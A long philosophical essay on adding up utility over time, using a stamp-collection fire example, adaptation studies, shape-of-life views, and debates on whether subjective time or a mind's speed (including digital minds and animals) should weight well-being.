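When the changes in a level are added up, every level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This works for any quantity that goes up and down, such as stamps, money or health. For a smoothly changing level, the equivalent is $\int_0^T L'(t)\,dt = L(T) - L(0)$.

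The levels that cancel are the ones Bob lived at during the ten weeks. The integral is 2 if the fire comes at the end of week 1 and 18 if it comes at the end of week 9, but the net change is 0 in both cases.

The two counts are still related. Suppose each stamp gives Bob 0.02 units a week for as long as he owns it, so that his rate of pleasure is $0.02\,L(t)$. On a graph of $L(t)$, the number of stamps he owns, against time, the net change is the difference in height between the two ends, and the integral is proportional to the area under the curve. Each stamp that burns after four weeks has already added 0.08 units to the integral, and later events can't remove them.

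(The hundredth stamp probably gives less pleasure than the first. In that case we have to draw the graph of Bob's pleasure itself and not of his stamps, but the loss still affects only the area to the right of the fire.)

### The cost of the fire

To get a general formula, we compare two versions of the same period. Let $u_0(t)$ be the agent's instant utility at time $t$ if the loss doesn't happen, and $u_1(t)$ the instant utility if it does. The cost is the difference between the two integrals. Up to the time $s$ of the loss, the two curves are the same and cancel out, which leaves

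$$C(s) = \int_s^T \big(u_0(t) - u_1(t)\big)\,dt .$$

For the fire, this is 6 × (2 − 0) = 12. The arbitrary choice of zero, which reversed the ranking of the concert and the walk, doesn't affect this result because both versions last until $T$. It would matter if the fire also shortened Bob's life.

The harder problem is that nobody observes $u_0$. To say how much utility Bob lost because of the fire, we have to estimate how his weeks would have gone without it, and the answer depends heavily on that estimate. The table below keeps the stamps and the fire the same and varies only how Bob feels during the last six weeks.

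| After week 4 | Weekly rate without the fire | Weekly rate with the fire | Cost of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 2 | 0 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| The pleasure was about to fade anyway | 0.5 | 0 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Bob takes up chess instead | 2 | 1.5 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Bob grieves for two weeks | 2 | −3 for two weeks, then 0 | 2 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 18 |
| Bob is away and hears of it two weeks later | 2 | 2 for two weeks, then 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

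The net change is 0 in every row. The fading and the chess lead to the same harm, in the first case because there was little left to lose, and in the second because Bob lost a great deal but replaced most of it.

Grief takes the rate below neutral, so the loss causes pain as well as removing pleasure. Bob's total for the ten weeks is 8 − 6 = 2. With a third week of grief it would be −1, and he would have been better off over that period if he had never owned stamps.

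In the last row, Bob's album burns at the end of week 4, but he loses nothing for two weeks because he is on holiday and still thinks of it fondly. This follows from measuring experienced utility. He is already worse off during the holiday only by some other standard, such as whether his preferences are satisfied.

When there are several losses, the amounts the formula gives for each also don't always add up to the total shortfall. Suppose a flood at the end of week 7 would have destroyed the collection if the fire had not. The fire then deprives Bob of only three weeks of pleasure, which lowers his total by 6. The flood lowers it by 0, because there is nothing left to destroy. But without either of them Bob would have reached 20, and he ends at 8, so together they lower his total by 12. Gains and losses of stamps do add up, which may be why people find the net change so natural.

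### The painter and the final auction

The commenter on *Total Utility is Illusionary* who described the burnt collection also describes a painter who cares only about their reputation at death, measured by what their pictures fetch at one final auction. The painter gets no joy from painting. Shortly before the auction, a fire destroys the warehouse holding the pictures. The commenter says that the painter's lifetime utility is zero, and that years of owning the pictures and expecting a great success add nothing to it.

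Suppose the painter works for twenty years and the auction is worth 1,000 units. The rate is 0 throughout, and all of the utility would have come at the end. The fire takes away 1,000 units because it prevents that future utility. Bob loses less the later the fire comes, since he has fewer weeks left to enjoy the stamps. The painter loses more, since a fire in year 2 leaves eighteen years to paint new pictures, while a fire on the eve of the auction leaves none.

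The painter's good prospects during those years were not a good in addition to the auction itself. In year 10, a 90 per cent chance of a successful auction was worth 900 units in expectation, but that 900 was a forecast of the auction's value. If we counted it every year for twenty years, we would get 18,000 units from an event worth 1,000.

Adding up the gains and losses in the forecast works slightly better. The forecast rises from 0 to 900 over the years and falls back to 0 with the fire, so the net change is 0, which is the right total. But it is right only because the forecast began at 0. If the painter came from a famous family and the forecast started at 500, the net change would be −500, even though the painter would have felt exactly the same. This is because the net change measures how the outcome compares with the original expectation.

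Real painters usually enjoy hoping. If the prospect of the auction gave this painter 5 units of pleasure a year, the integral would include 100 units from those 20 years, and the fire would not remove them. The commenter stipulates that the painter gets no such pleasure, so the example doesn't show that hopeful years are generally worthless.

The 1,000 units are also probably not experienced utility. Suppose the painter dies in their sleep the night before the auction, and the warehouse burns an hour later. The fire changes nothing they experience, so the integral includes no loss from it, although they would have given almost anything to prevent it. A reputation that matters to someone only at their death seems more like a weight in their choices than something they will experience.

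### How far people recover

We chose the numbers in Bob's case, but for real losses the size of the integral depends largely on how quickly $u_1$ returns towards $u_0$. Psychologists call this recovery hedonic adaptation. Set-point theory is the strong claim that people return to a baseline level of happiness after almost any event. If that happened within a year, even a terrible loss would take away little utility over a lifetime.

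Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the disabled participants in a 1978 study by Brickman and co-authors were significantly less satisfied than the control group, though the samples were tiny. People often miscite the study as evidence that paraplegics are as happy as everyone else.

A better estimate requires following the same people from before the loss. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British survey that asks over 10,000 adults every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They looked at people whose disability kept them from working, including 61 who became disabled and had answered the survey in five consecutive years. The average satisfaction of these 61 was about 4.8 in each of the two years before, 3.7 in the year they became disabled and 4.1 two years later, so they had regained roughly a third of the drop. Among those disabled by an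 accident, satisfaction fell by nearly 2 points and slightly more than half of that was regained, but there were very few of them.

The main estimates control for income, age and other circumstances. They also allow the effect of a disability to depend on how many of the previous three years the person was already disabled. The researchers classed a disability as severe if the person couldn't do at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs or dressing. A moderate disability lowers satisfaction by 0.41 points at first and by 0.20 after three years. For a severe one, the figures are 0.60 and 0.41.

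For a moderate disability, the equation implies that satisfaction is 0.41, 0.34 and 0.27 points lower in the first three years and 0.20 points lower from then on. If the 0.20-point drop lasts for the rest of a decade, the total loss is about 2.4 point-years, where a point-year is one point of satisfaction lost for one year. Without any adaptation, the first-year drop would persist and the total would be 4.1 point-years.

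Another standard method gives a very different answer. The estimates above come from a fixed-effects model, which compares each person with the same person in other years. Oswald and Powdthavee also ran a random-effects model, which uses differences between people as well. In that model, the drop for moderate disability starts at 0.63 and grows to 0.77, so the loss over ten years is about 7.4 point-years, three times as much as in the fixed-effects model. They report that the psychologist Richard Lucas found essentially no adaptation to disability in the same British and German surveys. They suspect his methods were closer to random effects, but they could not fully explain the disagreement.

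One reason to prefer fixed effects is that a method that compares different people may attribute part of an earlier gap to the disability. The people who became disabled scored 4.8 beforehand, when the average for people without a disability was 5.3. But some of them had probably been getting ill for years, so their "before" score already reflected part of the loss, and comparing them with their earlier selves understates that loss.

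Later studies suggest that no single rate of recovery applies to every disability. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans from before they first had difficulty with a basic daily activity. When the difficulty was temporary, their wellbeing returned on average to its original level. When it lasted, they adapted much less. The temporary cases are weak evidence of psychological recovery, because those people got back what they had lost. In a British thesis covering 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that severity mattered most, and that even a short-term disability, if severe, lowered wellbeing by about half a point on a 7-point scale in its first year.

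People also differ in how well they adapt to a loss. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) covers 307 people who became disabled, in a sample of 11,680. After four years of disability, the moderately agreeable ones were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than the moderately disagreeable ones. An average recovery of 50 per cent could therefore include some people who recover almost completely and others who hardly recover.

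The evidence against full recovery is stronger for unemployment. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) is a fifteen-year study of more than 24,000 people in Germany. Satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then moved back towards its old level, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they found new jobs. So a loss can keep reducing a person's utility after they have replaced what they lost. If Bob bought a hundred new stamps in week 7 but got only 1.5 units a week from them because he now worried about fires, the missing half unit a week would still count towards the utility he lost because of the first fire.

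Studies differ on whether a second loss hurts less than the first. The fifteen-year study found that people who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell. *Scarring* (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey, 1999) used eleven years of the German panel and found that past unemployment lowers wellbeing in general but reduces the effect of current unemployment.

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used twenty years of German data to compare how people adapt to several kinds of event. It could not reject complete adaptation to divorce, widowhood or being laid off, but this does not show that adaptation is complete. The review *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* lists divorce and the death of a spouse among the events with lasting effects. Clark, Diener and colleagues found little sign that men adapt to unemployment.

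Clark and his co-authors also found that satisfaction often changes before the event. The formula starts at the moment of the loss, so it misses the dread beforehand. For a foreseeable loss, we should start the integral when the agent first expects it. Bob didn't expect the fire, so his integral still starts when it happens.

All of these studies use people's ratings of their own lives, but the integral needs instant utility. A disabled person might rate their life a 7 because they have lowered their standard, without being as happy as before. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that this makes a lasting drop in the ratings hard to explain, and that scores for psychiatric distress recover too. The second point is stronger, because the partial recovery they report is exactly what we would see if people had only partly lowered their standard. Oswald and Powdthavee also mention a study by Riis and co-authors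 that measured people's mood as they went about their lives, which is much closer to instant utility. It found little evidence that kidney patients on dialysis were less happy than healthy people.

Oswald and Powdthavee think courts should account for adaptation when they compensate people for an injury. If the aim is to restore the person's original level of utility, the payment needed each year falls as they adapt, and a judge can award the whole series as a lump sum. Someone who adapts quickly would therefore get less. That follows if compensation is for lost experience, but a person who has adapted to using a wheelchair may still want very much to walk, and adding up their experienced utility over time leaves that desire out.

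### Is losing bad in itself?

So far we have treated a loss as bad only because the agent feels worse than they would have otherwise. Some philosophers think that a fall in momentary well-being is also bad for a person in itself, and a rise good in itself, in addition to the value of the moments on either side. They use this to explain what Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls the shape of a life hypothesis, roughly the claim that an upward slope makes a life better than a downward one.

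The simplest way to write the view as a formula is to add a term to the integral. Let $G_u$ be the sum of all the rises in instant utility and $D_u$ the sum of all the falls:

$$V = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt + \lambda\,(G_u - D_u).$$

Because $u$ is a rate per week, $\lambda$ must be a length of time for the two terms to have the same units. If $\lambda$ is one week, a drop of 2 units a week is as bad in itself as spending one week 2 units lower. The fire then lowers the total by 12 + 2 = 14 units. If Bob's pleasure was about to fade to 0.5 anyway, most of the drop would have happened without the fire, so the fire lowers the total by only 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 units.

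By the identity for net change, gains minus losses add up to $u(T) - u(0)$, so the new term equals $\lambda\,(u(T) - u(0))$ and leaves out every fall that the agent later makes up for. If Bob's pleasure collapses in week 4 and is back at 2 by week 10, the extra badness of the collapse and the extra goodness of the recovery cancel out. It also doesn't matter whether he falls in a minute or over a month. Someone who thinks sudden falls are worse would need a formula in which steep slopes count more than in proportion to their steepness.

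One could let falls count for more than rises. Suppose Bob had no pleasure from stamps before he bought them. Buying them is then a rise of 2 and the fire a fall of 2. If a fall gets the weight $\lambda_D$ and a rise gets $\lambda_G$, the total for his ten weeks is

$$8 + 2\lambda_G - 2\lambda_D .$$

This is negative if $\lambda_D$ exceeds $\lambda_G$ by more than four weeks. Bob would then have been better off never owning the stamps, although he enjoyed them for a month and felt no pain when they burned. That seems hard to believe about stamps. It is perhaps less absurd about losing a child, but in that case grief alone could make the integral negative.

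The obvious objection to the extra term is double counting. Losing something usually hurts, and $u_1$ already includes both that hurt and the lower rate afterwards. If we add the fall as well, we seem to count the harm from Bob's fire two or three times.

The objection fails as a point about arithmetic, because the integral and the extra term measure different things, and one can change without the other. If the fire came at the end of week 9, Bob would lose only 2 units of pleasure, but the fall would be just as large. A defender of the view can also ask us to compare two lives with the same levels of momentary well-being in opposite orders, where those levels already include how each person feels about the direction of their life. If the improving life is still better, feelings we have already counted can't explain the difference.

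The objection is stronger against the evidence for the view than against the view itself. In real life, declines nearly always feel bad, and it is hard to imagine one that doesn't change how any moment feels. When we try, we may well include the disappointment without noticing. So a preference for the improving life only weakly supports an extra term, at least until we can rule out that the preference comes from feelings we were supposed to hold fixed.

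Everyone's mood falls and rises many times a day, and on this view each fall is a small harm. One can accept that these harms are too small to notice, or count only large or lasting falls. The second option needs a threshold, and it isn't obvious where to set it. Either way, the value of week 5 depends on what week 4 was like, so the view is incompatible with the separability of times.

### When the harm happens

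The fire lowers Bob's total utility by 12 units, but it isn't obvious when it harms him. One answer is that it harms him at the moment of the fire. Another is that the harm at each time is the difference $u_0(t) - u_1(t)$. This is 0 up to the end of week 4 and 2 units a week in weeks 5 to 10, so on this answer the fire harms Bob throughout those six weeks. In the version where he is on holiday, the harm begins only when he hears the news.

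Philosophers care about this mainly because of death. Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Suppose Bob dies at the end of week 4 instead of losing his stamps. He misses the same 12 units, but it is hard to say when missing them is bad for him. In *Well-Being and Death* (2009), Ben Bradley defends the same answer as for the fire, that death is bad for a person at those later times when their life would have been going well. This requires a dead person to have a well-being of zero. Critics reply that the dead, like stones, have no level of well-being at all. In that case $u_1$ has no value in week 7, and we can't subtract it from anything.

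The size of the loss may not depend on who is right. We can compare the 8 units of the shorter life with the 20 units of the longer one without assigning a value to any week after Bob's death. One could then say that death is bad for him but not at any particular time. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* examines a similar claim about the shape of a life. It distinguishes two senses of "shape" and argues that a life's shape can be good or bad for us at particular moments in only one of these senses.

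The formula gives a strange date for the painter's harm. The two curves are both at 0 on the day of the fire and differ only on the day the auction would have taken place. If the painter is alive on that later day, the formula dates the harm to then, even though the auction never happens.

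## Measuring duration when a mind runs faster or slower

All the integrals so far have measured time by the clock. Bob's 8 units before the fire came from four calendar weeks at 2 units a week, and we never asked how much experience he fits into a week. Ignoring that question is probably harmless when we compare healthy adults, but much less clearly so for a hummingbird or a simulated human brain running on a fast computer.

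### Intensity and rate of experience

An agent can gain or lose utility quickly because each moment feels very good or very bad, or because it has a lot of experience in each clock hour. Instant utility, $u(t)$, covers the intensity. The rate of experience, $r(t)$, is how much experience the agent has per unit of clock time, relative to a reference mind whose rate is 1. The total is then

$$I_r=\int_0^T u(t)\,r(t)\,dt .$$

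Take a pain of intensity 5, so that $u=-5$ per minute, and compare an ordinary mind with one that runs 100 times as fast.

| | Clock time | $r$ | Total without $r$ | Total with $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mind in pain for ten clock minutes | 10 min | 1 | −50 | −50 |
| Fast mind in pain for ten clock minutes | 10 min | 100 | −50 | −5,000 |
| Fast mind going through the ordinary mind's episode | 0.1 min | 100 | −0.5 | −50 |

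In the middle row, the fast mind has 1,000 minutes of experience, or nearly seventeen hours. In the last row, it has ten minutes of experience, as the ordinary mind does, but in six seconds of clock time.

The last row illustrates a general result. Suppose an episode contains $S$ minutes of experience and has instant utility $u(s)$ at minute $s$. A mind with a constant rate $k$ finishes it in $S/k$ clock minutes, and its total is

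$$\int_0^{S/k} u(kt)\,k\,dt=\int_0^S u(s)\,ds .$$

The speed $k$ cancels, so the same episode has the same total at any speed. Without the factor $r$, the total would be $1/k$ as large.

Multiplying by $r$ works only if $u$ is a rate per minute of experience. If we measured the fast mind's pain as 500 units per clock minute, that number would already include the speed, and multiplying by $r$ would count it twice.

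Bob's two hours in the cinema are worth 5 units an hour at his mind's usual speed. If his mind runs twice as fast, the film is worth 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 units with $r$ and 10 without it. But this assumes he enjoys the film as much as before. It would seem to him to play in slow motion, and if boredom brought $u$ down to 1, the total with $r$ would be only 4.

The total depends only on the product of $u$ and $r$, unless we transform instant utility by a function $v$, as in the first of the 1997 theorems. We then need to know $u$ and $r$ separately. For example, a pain of 10 at normal speed and a pain of 5 at double speed both come to 10 units per clock minute. But if badness grows with the square of intensity, they come to 100 and 50.

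### Why subjective time seems to be what counts

Anyone who multiplies by $r$ accepts what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the principle of subjective rate of time. It says that when the duration of an experience matters in its own right, we should measure it in subjective time. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends the same conclusion but criticizes Bostrom and Yudkowsky for more or less just stating it.

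The usual case for the principle relies on brain emulation, a hypothetical technology in which a program reproduces how a particular brain works. Suppose an emulated woman has a ten-minute headache in a virtual house. We then run the same program, house included, on hardware 100 times as fast. The computer performs the same steps in the same order, and she has the same thoughts and complains in the same words, but the headache lasts six seconds. She can't notice any difference. If we measure duration by clock time, her headache is now a hundredth as bad, which many people find absurd.

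Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) turns this intuition into an argument. Its premise is that if two experiences are exactly alike for the people having them, they are equally good or bad. Five minutes of pain at an ordinary pace feels the same as ten minutes of the same pain while time seems to pass twice as fast, so the post concludes that the two are equally bad. Someone who measures duration by the clock could object that ten minutes of pain is ten one-minute pains, and that ten pains are worse than five. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only when everything else is equal, and here the pace differs.

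The thesis also argues that subjective time is real. If every process in someone's brain slowed down but her experience didn't, she could experience a conversation before it took place. So her experience must slow down too, at least if it depends on what her brain is doing. This is hard to deny, but it only shows that $r$ can vary, not that $r$ belongs in a measure of how well her life goes.

Measuring duration by felt time would also change the totals for ordinary lives, because agonising hours seem long and enjoyable ones short. Suppose an hour at −4 feels like ninety minutes and an hour at +4 feels like forty. The two hours cancel out by clock time but add up to −6 + 2.7 = −3.3 by felt time. Vacchablogga takes this to support pessimism about life in general.

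We haven't defended the calculation's assumption that "subjective time" means the same thing for the emulation and the patient. The emulation's rate goes up because its entire mind runs faster, but nobody has shown that a patient's brain runs one and a half times as fast when an hour seems to drag. The term might refer to two different things, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

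### What speed would be worth to a digital mind

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the principle to conscious software. They think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times as fast as people, given enough hardware, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They also think that if such a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, the subjective years are the correct measure of what it gains from a longer life.

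"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" treats speed as one of several ways for a digital mind to become a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. At moderate speeds, running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware. If running a mind at human speed cost $1,000 a year, $100,000 would buy it about a hundred subjective years in one calendar year, whereas a rich human can't buy anything comparable.

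The same money would also run a hundred copies at human speed for a year. At 2 units per subjective year, the copies together total 200 units, the same as the single fast mind. But the fast mind's extra years go to someone who already exists, so they count even on views that give no weight to creating additional people, which is why Shulman and Bostrom single them out.

The options also give different totals if we measure duration by the clock. The fast mind then gains only 2 units, while the copies still gain 200 between them. Rejecting the principle of subjective time would therefore remove one way for the total well-being of digital minds to become large, but copying could still make it large.

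### What a longer-feeling pain might consist in

Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that we shouldn't be confident that $r$ matters, because we have only a hazy idea of what it measures. He grants that a longer pain is worse. His question is what, exactly, there is more of when a pain feels longer but takes the same time on the clock. (By this he means a clock that travels with the sufferer. According to the theory of relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how long the pain lasted, but they all agree on what the sufferer's own clock shows.)

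Mogensen looks at felt duration, which is part of the experience itself. He sets aside judged duration, which is how long a person thinks something took, because someone in pain for six minutes is no better off if she believes, during it and forever afterwards, that it lasted five. There is some evidence that felt and judged duration differ. In studies he cites by Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues, people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute.

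A fast mind raises a further difficulty, because its normal pace presumably feels neither fast nor slow to it. Mogensen proposes finding out what changes in one person's mind when time seems to drag or fly, then asking whether the normal value of that variable differs between kinds of minds. He considers two candidates.

One candidate is the speed of thought. People in accidents often report that time slowed down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such cases by saying that the person's thoughts speed up, so outside events seem slow in comparison. Mogensen finds this a plausible account of the feeling, but he can't see why a pain should be worse merely because the accompanying thoughts move faster relative to the outside world. If racing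 thoughts make someone dwell on the pain or expect the worst, it may well hurt more, but that is a change in $u$ rather than in duration.

This seems right about the car, where the student's thoughts speed up and a pain in his leg might not. It is less convincing about the emulation, because the processes that produce the pain also run 100 times as fast, so Mogensen needs the separate argument he gives for that case.

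Speed of thought also lacks a unit, because nobody knows how to measure an amount of conscious thinking. The problem is worse when two minds differ more. Mogensen likens comparing amounts of thinking in very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. If $r$ depends on amounts of thinking, we might be able to compare its value for two people, but perhaps not for a person and a bee.

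### Experience in frames

The other candidate does have a unit, the frame. Some researchers think that conscious experience comes in discrete frames, like a film. Mogensen mentions that people sometimes see a spinning disk turn backwards in steady light. Wheels in films can appear to do the same because the camera catches them just short of a full turn each time, so perhaps vision takes samples too. He also describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and co-authors, who showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled if they came within 450 milliseconds. But with three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were much closer together. We would expect this if the brain collects information for about 450 milliseconds, produces a result and starts again.

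Carla Merino-Rajme builds a theory of felt duration on this idea, which goes back to the nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer. Each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event's felt duration is the number of frames it fills. The rate of experience would then be a mind's frame rate divided by the reference mind's. If the reference mind has two frames a second and another has 200, the second mind has $r=100$.

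Mogensen denies that a pain with 100 times as many frames is therefore 100 times as bad, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible even if ours isn't like that. If such a mind has a single unbroken frame for as long as it stays conscious, then on a count of frames, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Saying that it has no frames, or infinitely many, doesn't help either. Frames could matter for minds that have them and clock time for minds that don't, but it is then unclear how to compare the two kinds of mind.

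So a defender of frames has to explain why dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse. Mogensen considers two explanations. The first is that a mind with more frames picks up finer detail. Suppose a pain alternates rapidly between intensities 2 and 8. A slow mind blurs these into a steady 5, while a fast one feels each of them. If badness grows with the square of intensity, the pain's average badness is 25 for the slow mind and (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for the fast one. But this explanation doesn't apply to a steady pain, so it can't justify a general multiplier. It also assumes that a slow mind feels only the average intensity, which nobody has established.

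His other suggestion is that consciousness flickers. Perhaps each frame is a short burst of experience, $x$ milliseconds long, followed by a gap of $y$ milliseconds in which we feel nothing and don't notice it. If a higher frame rate shortens the gaps and leaves the bursts as long as before, more of each minute contains pain. This would clearly be worse, but only up to a limit. Once the gaps have gone, the pain fills the whole minute, and it has increased by a factor of

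$$\frac{x+y}{x}=1+\frac{y}{x}.$$

If consciousness comes in bursts of 10 milliseconds with gaps of 30, making the bursts more frequent could make a pain at most four times as bad. For a mind to suffer a million times as much as we do in this way, we would have to be conscious for only about a millionth of our waking lives. If the bursts shorten in proportion as they become more frequent, the pain gets no worse.

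Where this explanation works, the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time, once we correct for gaps we had overlooked. The explanation therefore doesn't support measuring pain by felt duration.

### Counting the frames instead of measuring them

The limit applies only if we add up the lengths of the bursts. If we counted them instead, the total for a series of frames with utilities $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$ would be $u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n$, and doubling the number of frames would double it, without limit. A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's online forum summary of the paper, suggests something like this for digital minds.

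Counting frames looks especially attractive if each frame takes no time. An hour of painful instants with gaps between them would then contain zero minutes of pain, so a measure based on duration would give it no weight. At two frames a second, counting would give 7,200 instances of pain.

But the result depends on what we count. The commenter counts the states of a physical system at each smallest unit of time, which amounts to measuring clock time in very small pieces. In the commenter's example, a simple mind passes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 is a conscious state worth one unit, so its total is 2. At half the speed, the same process takes eight units of time and its total is 4. Someone who counts the steps of the computation gets 2 at either speed, as the principle of subjective time requires. So the advice to count frames doesn't settle how to measure duration until someone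 explains which events are the frames of experience and why those are the ones that matter. Mogensen's problem of the continuous mind also remains.

### Simone's many lives

The emulated headache doesn't depend on any theory of felt duration, and Mogensen treats it separately. He imagines a woman called Simone whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record everything it does from birth to death. The recordings are then used to simulate her whole life. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour, but the computations are the same every time, and we assume that the experiences are too. Each copy's life seems to feel just as good or bad as Simone's did, and if it does, clock time can't be what matters.

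Mogensen accepts that felt duration would best explain the equality, but he denies that we have good reason to believe in the equality. One reason people give is that neither Simone nor her copies could tell the lives apart. But to check this, we have to pair moments in the different lives. If we pair them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because the fast copy is middle-aged when Simone is a newborn. The lives match if we pair moments by subjective time, but that assumes subjective time is the right way to compare the lives.

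Mogensen shows that two experiences can differ in value even when their moments can be paired so that nobody could tell the difference. Suppose a mind that remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds feels a constant pain, either for exactly one second or for two. We can pair each moment $t$ of the one-second pain with the moment $2t$ of the two-second pain, and the members of each pair are exactly alike, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

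This defeats the argument from indistinguishability, including the premise in the blog post, at least if "exactly alike" means that such a pairing exists. But it doesn't defeat the formula with $r$, because a mind that runs at the same speed in both cases has twice as much experience in two seconds as in one, so the formula also gives twice the badness. A defender of subjective time can agree with Mogensen about this example and still think that all of Simone's copies have equally good lives.

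To justify that, the defender could pair the moments by the steps of the computation. Simone's copies all go through the same steps, whereas the two-second mind presumably goes through more steps than the one-second mind. Mogensen considers a similar argument. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a sequence of states but nothing that represents how long each lasts. If minds are computations of that kind, the time they take shouldn't matter. He replies that leaving out time is a well-known defect of the model, since real thoughts and experiences take time and a complete theory of them has to include it. This is a fair point about the model, but the argument is about whether the time an experience takes affects how good or bad it is, and his reply doesn't show that it does.

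A commenter on the forum summary makes what seems to be a better reply. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pause between steps without slowing the signals, and a pause should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. Suppose the signals take 1 nanosecond per step and the pause lasts 9. Removing the pause makes the program run ten times as fast, but the signals are active for as long as before. If experience occurs only while the signals move, even someone who measures duration by ordinary clock time could therefore agree that the slow and fast runs are equally good. In this example, the reply covers speeds up to ten times the original. Going faster would require hardware with faster signals, and then the disagreement returns.

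Mogensen also answers an analogy with intensity, which he takes from the philosopher Jason Schukraft. We care about how much a burn hurts, not how hot the stove was, so perhaps we should also care about how long the pain feels, not how long it lasts. Mogensen thinks this compares the wrong things. The heat of the stove corresponds to how long the hand was on it, which everyone agrees doesn't matter. The duration that matters is that of the burning sensation, and we can measure it by the clock.

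### Lee's paradox

Geoffrey Lee starts closer to common sense than Mogensen but reaches a stranger view. In his draft *Subjective Duration* (Lee, 2013), he asks us to choose between two one-hour periods of equally intense pain, in one of which all our brain processes will run twice as fast. The faster hour will be like two normal ones, so it seems reasonable to choose the other. Lee thinks that most people, on reflection, want to integrate over subjective time rather than over clock time, as Kahneman and his co-authors do.

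He nevertheless argues that a stretch of experience has no felt length of its own. If it had one, stretching it should affect everything a person is experiencing at that moment. But when an unexpected sound seems to last longer than it does, a light that flickers at the same time doesn't seem to flicker more slowly. We also can't define felt length as the amount of detail or information in an experience. Hearing has much finer resolution in time than vision, yet time doesn't pass more slowly for our ears, and closing our eyes doesn't speed it up.

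Lee's main reason comes from his theory of how we experience time. He thinks that when you hear one note follow another, you have a single experience, which he calls an atom, that presents both notes and their order. Each atom presents its own short stretch of time, and a longer stretch of consciousness is just a series of atoms with no common subjective timeline. Atoms can overlap, unlike frames, so we can't always count them either.

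This leads to a paradox. Lee describes two people called Quickly and Slowly. Events seem to go by twice as fast to Quickly as they do to Slowly, so in our notation Slowly has twice Quickly's $r$. Both feel a constant pain of the same intensity for five minutes by the clock. If a long pain is nothing more than its moments, then neither pain contains more than the other, although it will seem to Slowly that more time has passed. By the same reasoning, five minutes of steady pain feels the same to one person as fifteen minutes of it, because we can pair their moments just as Mogensen pairs those of his one-second and two-second pains.

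Mogensen and Lee draw opposite conclusions from this pairing. Mogensen finds it obvious that the longer pain is worse, so he concludes that being alike moment by moment can't guarantee equal value. Lee is sure that clock time makes no difference to how an experience feels. He concludes that there may be no straightforward way to say how much pain an episode contains, in which case theories that add up pleasure and pain are ill-defined. On his view, $\int u\,dt$ has the same problem as $\int u\,r\,dt$, so choosing a different $r$ would not solve it.

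He can appeal only to how long a pain seems in retrospect to have lasted, which he admits is a poor substitute. If someone told you they would alter your impression afterwards so that the pain seemed short, you would hardly dread it less. Accepting his theory of atoms would require us to give up so much that it may be more reasonable to doubt the theory, for which the draft offers only a brief argument.

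The thesis on subjective time tries to explain what $r$ measures without appealing to felt length. Much like Arstila and Phillips, it understands subjective time as the speed of a mind's processing relative to events around it. It argues that well-being matters only because it happens to someone, and that each hour of a slower mind contains less of a subject for well-being to happen to. This would justify multiplying by $r$, but it is hard to say what an amount of subject is, especially if a person is only a series of experiences, a possibility that the thesis admits causes complications.

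### Flickering lights and other species

If other animals have a different $r$, this would affect how we compare their suffering with ours. The most discussed evidence is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. For humans it is about 60 hertz (flashes per second). Mogensen gives 146 hertz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 15 hertz for the leatherback turtle.

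If $r$ were proportional to these numbers, the flycatcher would have $r=146/60\approx2.4$ and the turtle $r=15/60=0.25$. Ten clock minutes of pain at intensity 5 would come to −122 for the bird and −12.5 for the turtle, compared with −50 for a human. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* similarly concludes that painful experiences of songbirds and honey bees probably involve more suffering per clock hour than those of comparable animals with slower rates of experience.

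Schukraft, who wrote that post for the research group Rethink Priorities, examines the measure in *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*. Researchers have measured it in more than 70 species, with results from about 7 to about 200 hertz. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their subjective experience of time, but only about a 40 per cent chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks those differences, even under ideal conditions.

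He has several reasons for caution about flicker-fusion frequency. It falls in dim light, but time doesn't slow down when we enter a dark room. It measures only vision, so it's of little use for studying bats, or rats, which feel their way with whiskers. Some researchers record the electrical response of the retina, which shows what the eye can register rather than what the animal consciously sees. Training animals to respond to flicker often gives lower figures. There is also limited experimental evidence that flicker fusion doesn't track how long animals judge an interval to be.

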